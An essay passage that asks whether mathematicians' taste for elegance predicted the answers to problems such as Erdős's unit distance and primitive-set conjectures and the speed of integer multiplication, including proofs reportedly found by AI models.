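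*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a joint commentary by nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), explains why people believed Erdős's conjecture. None of the nine says that experts trusted the grid because it was elegant. Timothy Gowers had been persuaded by a related conjecture about how many different distances n points must have. The unit distance conjecture implies this related conjecture, which other mathematicians had already proved almost completely. That is weak support, because a false statement can imply a true one.

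Thomas Bloom points to Erdős's steady belief in the conjecture and to the decades in which nobody improved on the grid. He adds that people probably spent most of their effort trying to prove the conjecture, so the lack of a counterexample was weaker evidence than it seemed. Will Sawin explains why someone who looked for a counterexample might have given up. The natural first attempt is to replace the grid's number system with another fixed one and take more and more points, but this gives exactly Erdős's bound again, and the bound improves only when the dimension keeps increasing.

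Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample with number systems of limited dimension. He thought of letting the dimension grow, but found the idea daunting and knew that it often fails. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the nine would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as studying the model's proof. If she is right, the main error was the forecast that a search would be a waste of time.

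### A proof from "The Book"

Another of Erdős's problems had the answer people expected but an unexpected proof. It concerns *primitive* sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured (number 1196 on a website that lists Erdős's problems) that the sum of 1/(a log a) over all numbers a in a primitive set is at most 1, plus an amount that tends to zero as the smallest number in the set increases.

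The conjectured limit of 1 had better evidence behind it than its neatness. The numbers with exactly k prime factors form a primitive set, and their total approaches 1 as k grows, so the limit could not be lower. The best upper bound was about 1.399, proved by the mathematician Jared Lichtman.

In April 2026 an amateur, Liam Price, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which found a proof. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. It builds a chain by starting from a number and repeatedly dividing at random by one of the current number's prime-power divisors, with probabilities that depend on the logarithms of the primes, until it reaches 1. From 12, for example, the chain moves to 6 with probability 0.28, to 3 with probability 0.28 and to 4 with probability 0.44.

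Every number in the chain divides the one before it, so it can pass through at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of hitting the members therefore sum to at most 1. With suitable starting points, the probability of hitting each large number is close to its score, which gives the conjectured bound.

Much of the earlier work had in effect used a different chain, which always removes the largest prime factor. The mathematician Terence Tao says in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of human aesthetics and convention. Taste may have led mathematicians to overlook this approach, though habit would have had the same effect.

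Lichtman also thought the proof beautiful. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes him as calling it a "Book Proof", after "The Book" in which Erdős said God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. But Lichtman told Scientific American that the model's raw text was "quite poor", and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof.

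### How fast can anyone multiply?

For integer multiplication, people openly relied on elegance. The school method takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could be faster. According to *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, he reasoned that someone would already have found a faster method if one existed.

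Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in Kolmogorov's seminar, found a faster method within a week. He split each number into two halves, a and b for one number and c and d for the other. The school method needs four products, ac, ad, bc and bd. The sum ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, so three multiplications are enough. Applying the same trick to the halves, then to their halves, reduces the total to about n^1.58 steps.

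In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n × log n × log log n steps. They conjectured that the fastest possible method would take about n × log n. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover the Perfect Way to Multiply* (2019) attributes this to a hunch that such a basic operation must have a more elegant limit. Martin Fürer, who later improved on their method, told the magazine that this was the general consensus "just from an aesthetic point of view". An article in Communications of the ACM reports the same complaint about the log log n factor, that "it doesn't look nice".

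In 2019, Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* showed that half of the conjecture was right by removing the extra factor. Researchers at Aarhus University had already argued that n log n was the fastest possible if another unproven conjecture was true, which was some evidence for the other half that did not depend on taste.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an integer multiplication algorithm, which one of its models had found, that takes on the order of n(log n)^(1−ε) steps for a small positive constant ε. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that experts had widely believed n log n to be optimal, and that they had expected most of the other results in the same release to be true, but not this one. If the Aarhus argument is correct, the new algorithm also disproves the conjecture on which that argument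 relies.

Fürer's principle correctly predicted that people could remove an ugly factor, but it was no reason to think that they couldn't improve on the first tidy-looking formula.

### Elegant in advance and elegant afterwards

An optimum can be elegant even if nobody guesses it. The well-known fast method for computing the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, takes about n log n operations, and researchers had long wondered whether they could reduce the log n factor. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the true minimum in the standard model is about n√(log n). Researchers had also long conjectured that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n², but Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports OpenAI's result that it grows as n^(9/4). Both answers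 are short formulas, so someone who had predicted only that the answer would be simple would have been right.

Predicting that the answer will be simple is much weaker than naming the formula. Suppose the answer is simple 80 per cent of the time and a forecaster can think of five equally plausible simple formulas. Even if the list always includes the right one when the answer is simple, any single guess will be right only 16 per cent of the time. To do better, the forecaster needs a reason to prefer one formula, such as the 120-degree angle in a flat foam.

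People can also find a solution elegant after seeing it, even if they could not have guessed it. In the commentary on the unit distance proof, Noga Alon calls its use of number theory elegant, and Arul Shankar and Wood call the argument beautiful. They are praising the construction, since the dots are too complicated to draw. Weaire and Phelan's foam became the model for the walls of Beijing's Olympic swimming centre, although it is less uniform than the foam it replaced.

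Unless people admire winning solutions more often than losing ones, such praise is not evidence that good solutions are elegant. People often admire the losers too. Kelvin's cell, the cube and the square grid are all attractive, and if one of them had won, people would probably have cited it as proof that the best solution is beautiful.

Part of the elegance also comes from editing. Bloom writes that the model's original unit distance proof was valid, but people significantly improved it. The main ideas in the proof about eight charges came from GPT-6 Astra, and the first full version needed more than 90 pages of mathematics and an enormous computation. Kryvonos and colleagues simplified the argument and cut the computation by more than 99.9 per cent. Someone who had read only the finished papers would have poorly predicted what the models' own proofs looked like.
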